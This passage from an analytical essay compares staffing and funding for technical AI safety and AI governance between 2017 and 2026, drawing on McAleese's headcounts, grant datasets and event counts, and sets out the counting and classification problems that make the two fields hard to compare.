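In 2022 McAleese set out to count researchers, whereas the 2025 list includes 79 FTEs at organisations he classed as advocacy, such as Pause AI and ControlAI, so leaving them out makes the comparison fairer. Even so, the last row doesn't show that governance has hardly grown, because the list also leaves out Anthropic's policy staff.

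The 2022 figures are uncertain too. One critic reviewed the non-technical organisations and estimated that they had about 55 researchers, not the 93 then listed. McAleese had listed 15 full-time researchers at two groups that seemed to have none, and the critic believed that few people at CSET, a Washington think tank, focused on AI safety. McAleese removed the two groups and changed several other numbers, but kept CSET at 10. With 55 researchers, the non-technical share in 2022 would have been about 15%, making the later rise look steeper.

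Founding dates in the 2025 list suggest that some of the rise comes from differences in who was counted. Organisations listed as founded in 2023 or later have 195 of the 489 non-technical FTEs. The other 294 work at organisations that already existed in 2022, when McAleese counted only about 100 non-technical researchers in total. Either those organisations nearly tripled their non-technical staff, or the 2025 list includes people whom McAleese left out.

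Newer organisations employ 40% of the non-technical staff and 39% of the technical staff. If new institutes and campaigns had shifted the field towards governance, the non-technical share should have been clearly higher than the technical share. One reader of the 2025 analysis concluded that governance had been growing more slowly than technical safety.

The technical totals aren't fully comparable either. The 2022 total of 300 included about 80 independent researchers, academics and trainees whom McAleese found by checking who wrote on a specialist forum. The 2025 list consists almost entirely of organisations and university groups. It also includes the technical organisation Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40.

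Some separate evidence suggests that governance has grown. McAleese found 45 researchers who labelled themselves with "AI governance" on Google Scholar in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025. But people choose their own labels, and many who study AI governance aren't mainly worried about catastrophe. Counts of technical researchers can instead miss people who should be included. An academic at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley said that many people work on safety at institutions that don't describe themselves that way, and so are left out.

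Nobody seems to have published a reliable count for 2026. In April someone new to the field collected three years of documents about AI safety hiring and listed a current headcount among the facts still missing. The same person did find that research fellowships, mostly technical, expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, compared with perhaps several hundred from the 15 to 20 governance programmes. Many fellows will never get a job in the field, but if even a quarter of the research fellows do, they will add about as many people as the whole technical list for 2025.

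### Adding up the grants

An early spreadsheet of the field's budgets lists about $5.7 million for technical safety in 2017 and $2.1 million for "AI strategy", or governance. Strategy's share was about 27%, close to the non-technical share of staff in 2022. Several of the figures are guesses, but the spreadsheet includes the cost of safety teams at companies, which most later grant records leave out.

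The most detailed recent record is a dataset published in July 2026, which covers 323 events between 2005 and June 2026. According to the dataset, governance funding rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $3.6 million in 2021 and $18.4 million in 2023. Technical safety received $24.6 million in 2023, so governance had 43% of the combined funding. This is close to governance's 44% share of staff in McAleese's count for 2025.

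The match is less impressive than it looks. The 46-fold rise is so large partly because the 2018 figure was low. In 2015, Bostrom's centre had received $1.5 million, partly for technical work. The series also seems to omit the field's biggest governance grants, which went to CSET. CSET's two 2021 grants totalled nearly $47 million, but the series includes only $3.6 million for that year.

If the first CSET grant, of $55 million, is spread evenly over 2019 to 2023, governance funding comes to $12.5 million in 2020 instead of $1.5 million. In 2023 it comes to $29.4 million, more than technical safety received. Governance funding then slightly more than doubles between those years instead of growing twelvefold. Anyone who agrees with McAleese's critic that few people at CSET work on catastrophic risk could reasonably leave out most of this money, but whether it is counted determines which field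 received more in 2023.

Most of the money in the series may also come from one source. The two totals for 2023 add up to $43 million, and the dataset puts Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety that year at about $46 million. If the series mainly tracks that foundation, it shows how a small group of grantmakers divided their budget between two programmes. A funder's priorities can differ from those of the people around it. The effective altruists AE Studio surveyed alongside the alignment researchers rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk, but expected their community to rank AI risk first. That expectation was closer to how the largest funders spent their money than to the respondents' own answers.

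Grant totals also exclude what companies spend on their own research. The dataset lists only about $1 million in itemised grants for interpretability, although papers on it rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. The author describes this as attention growing faster than funding, but a simpler explanation is that AI companies, and now investors, pay for much of the work. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, raised $50 million in a single round. Since company safety research is largely technical, including it would probably shift the balance back towards alignment.

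### Government money and the problem of categories

Governments became major funders from 2023. The dataset includes about $159 million for Britain's institute, $74 million for a programme run by the British research agency ARIA, and $36.5 million for a Canadian institute. Governments account for about $339 million of the $764 million in itemised grants, nearly twice as much as Open Philanthropy but less than all private foundations together. Some of the government figures are announced multi-year budgets, so the institutes may not have spent all the money yet.

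Much of the government grant money pays scientists to test models. The dataset classes these tests as technical safety, but Reuel and colleagues would probably class most of them as governance. The dataset has nearly $97 million in itemised grants for testing, almost all of it from 2024 and 2025. Moving that sum from technical safety to governance would change the balance far more than any trend in the 2023 figures.

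An even larger sum, about $326 million or 43% of the itemised total, went to what the author calls field-building, which fits neither technical alignment nor governance. This category includes fellowships, general funds and the British government's money for its AI taskforce.

The figures for recent years are also incomplete because Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) hasn't published an official total for its AI funding. By one estimate, the foundation's 2025 giving to AI safety equals more than half the total of all the grants listed in the dataset. The dataset therefore can't show how the largest private funder has divided its money since the political opening.

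### Why more events don't always mean more activity

The author also counted events such as new organisations, papers and laws. By this measure, foundational theory and broad strategy fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% since 2024, while technical safety rose to about 60%. Of the 82 events since 2024 that weren't about money, 26 were about governance.

These counts partly reflect how thoroughly each period was searched. The counts for the early years rely heavily on other people's histories, which mention only what still seemed important later, while those for 2024 and 2025 draw on direct searches of government websites and company announcements. If 20 notable things happened in each of two years, but the histories recorded 2 from the first and a thorough search found 16 from the second, the chart would show eight times as much activity in the second year even though the level was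 the same.

The search can distort the balance between fields as well as the total. Laws and summits leave official records that are easy to find, but a failed experiment or a private briefing may leave none. The author warns about this and recommends relying more on money and publications. The author also took the names of many new organisations from McAleese's 2025 analysis, so the two sources aren't independent evidence that the field has spread into more organisations.

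### Where the three kinds of evidence agree

Governance was a small part of the field when Bostrom's centre opened and is now a large one. McAleese's counts and the grants both support this, and the leaders surveyed in 2026 wanted it to grow further. Its current size is much less certain. Its share of staff in 2025 was anywhere from under a third to nearly half under plausible counting rules, and either side could have received more grant money, depending on how CSET and model testing are classified. No staff count puts governance ahead, and including more company researchers would widen the technical lead.

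Staffing counts and grants show what people did, which may differ from what they considered most important. A skilled programmer might believe that a treaty matters more than technical work and still do more good as an alignment researcher than as a diplomat. The alignment researchers who wanted to slow AI in 2024 may have reasoned this way. Funders can only support people who apply, and a government can hire engineers to test models without having a view on whether alignment is solvable.

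The gap between leaders' stated priorities and the work people do may soon grow. Leaders at the summit ranked technical research tenth among the fields that needed more resources, but the fellowships that many of their organisations recruit from were training several technical researchers for every person they trained for governance.
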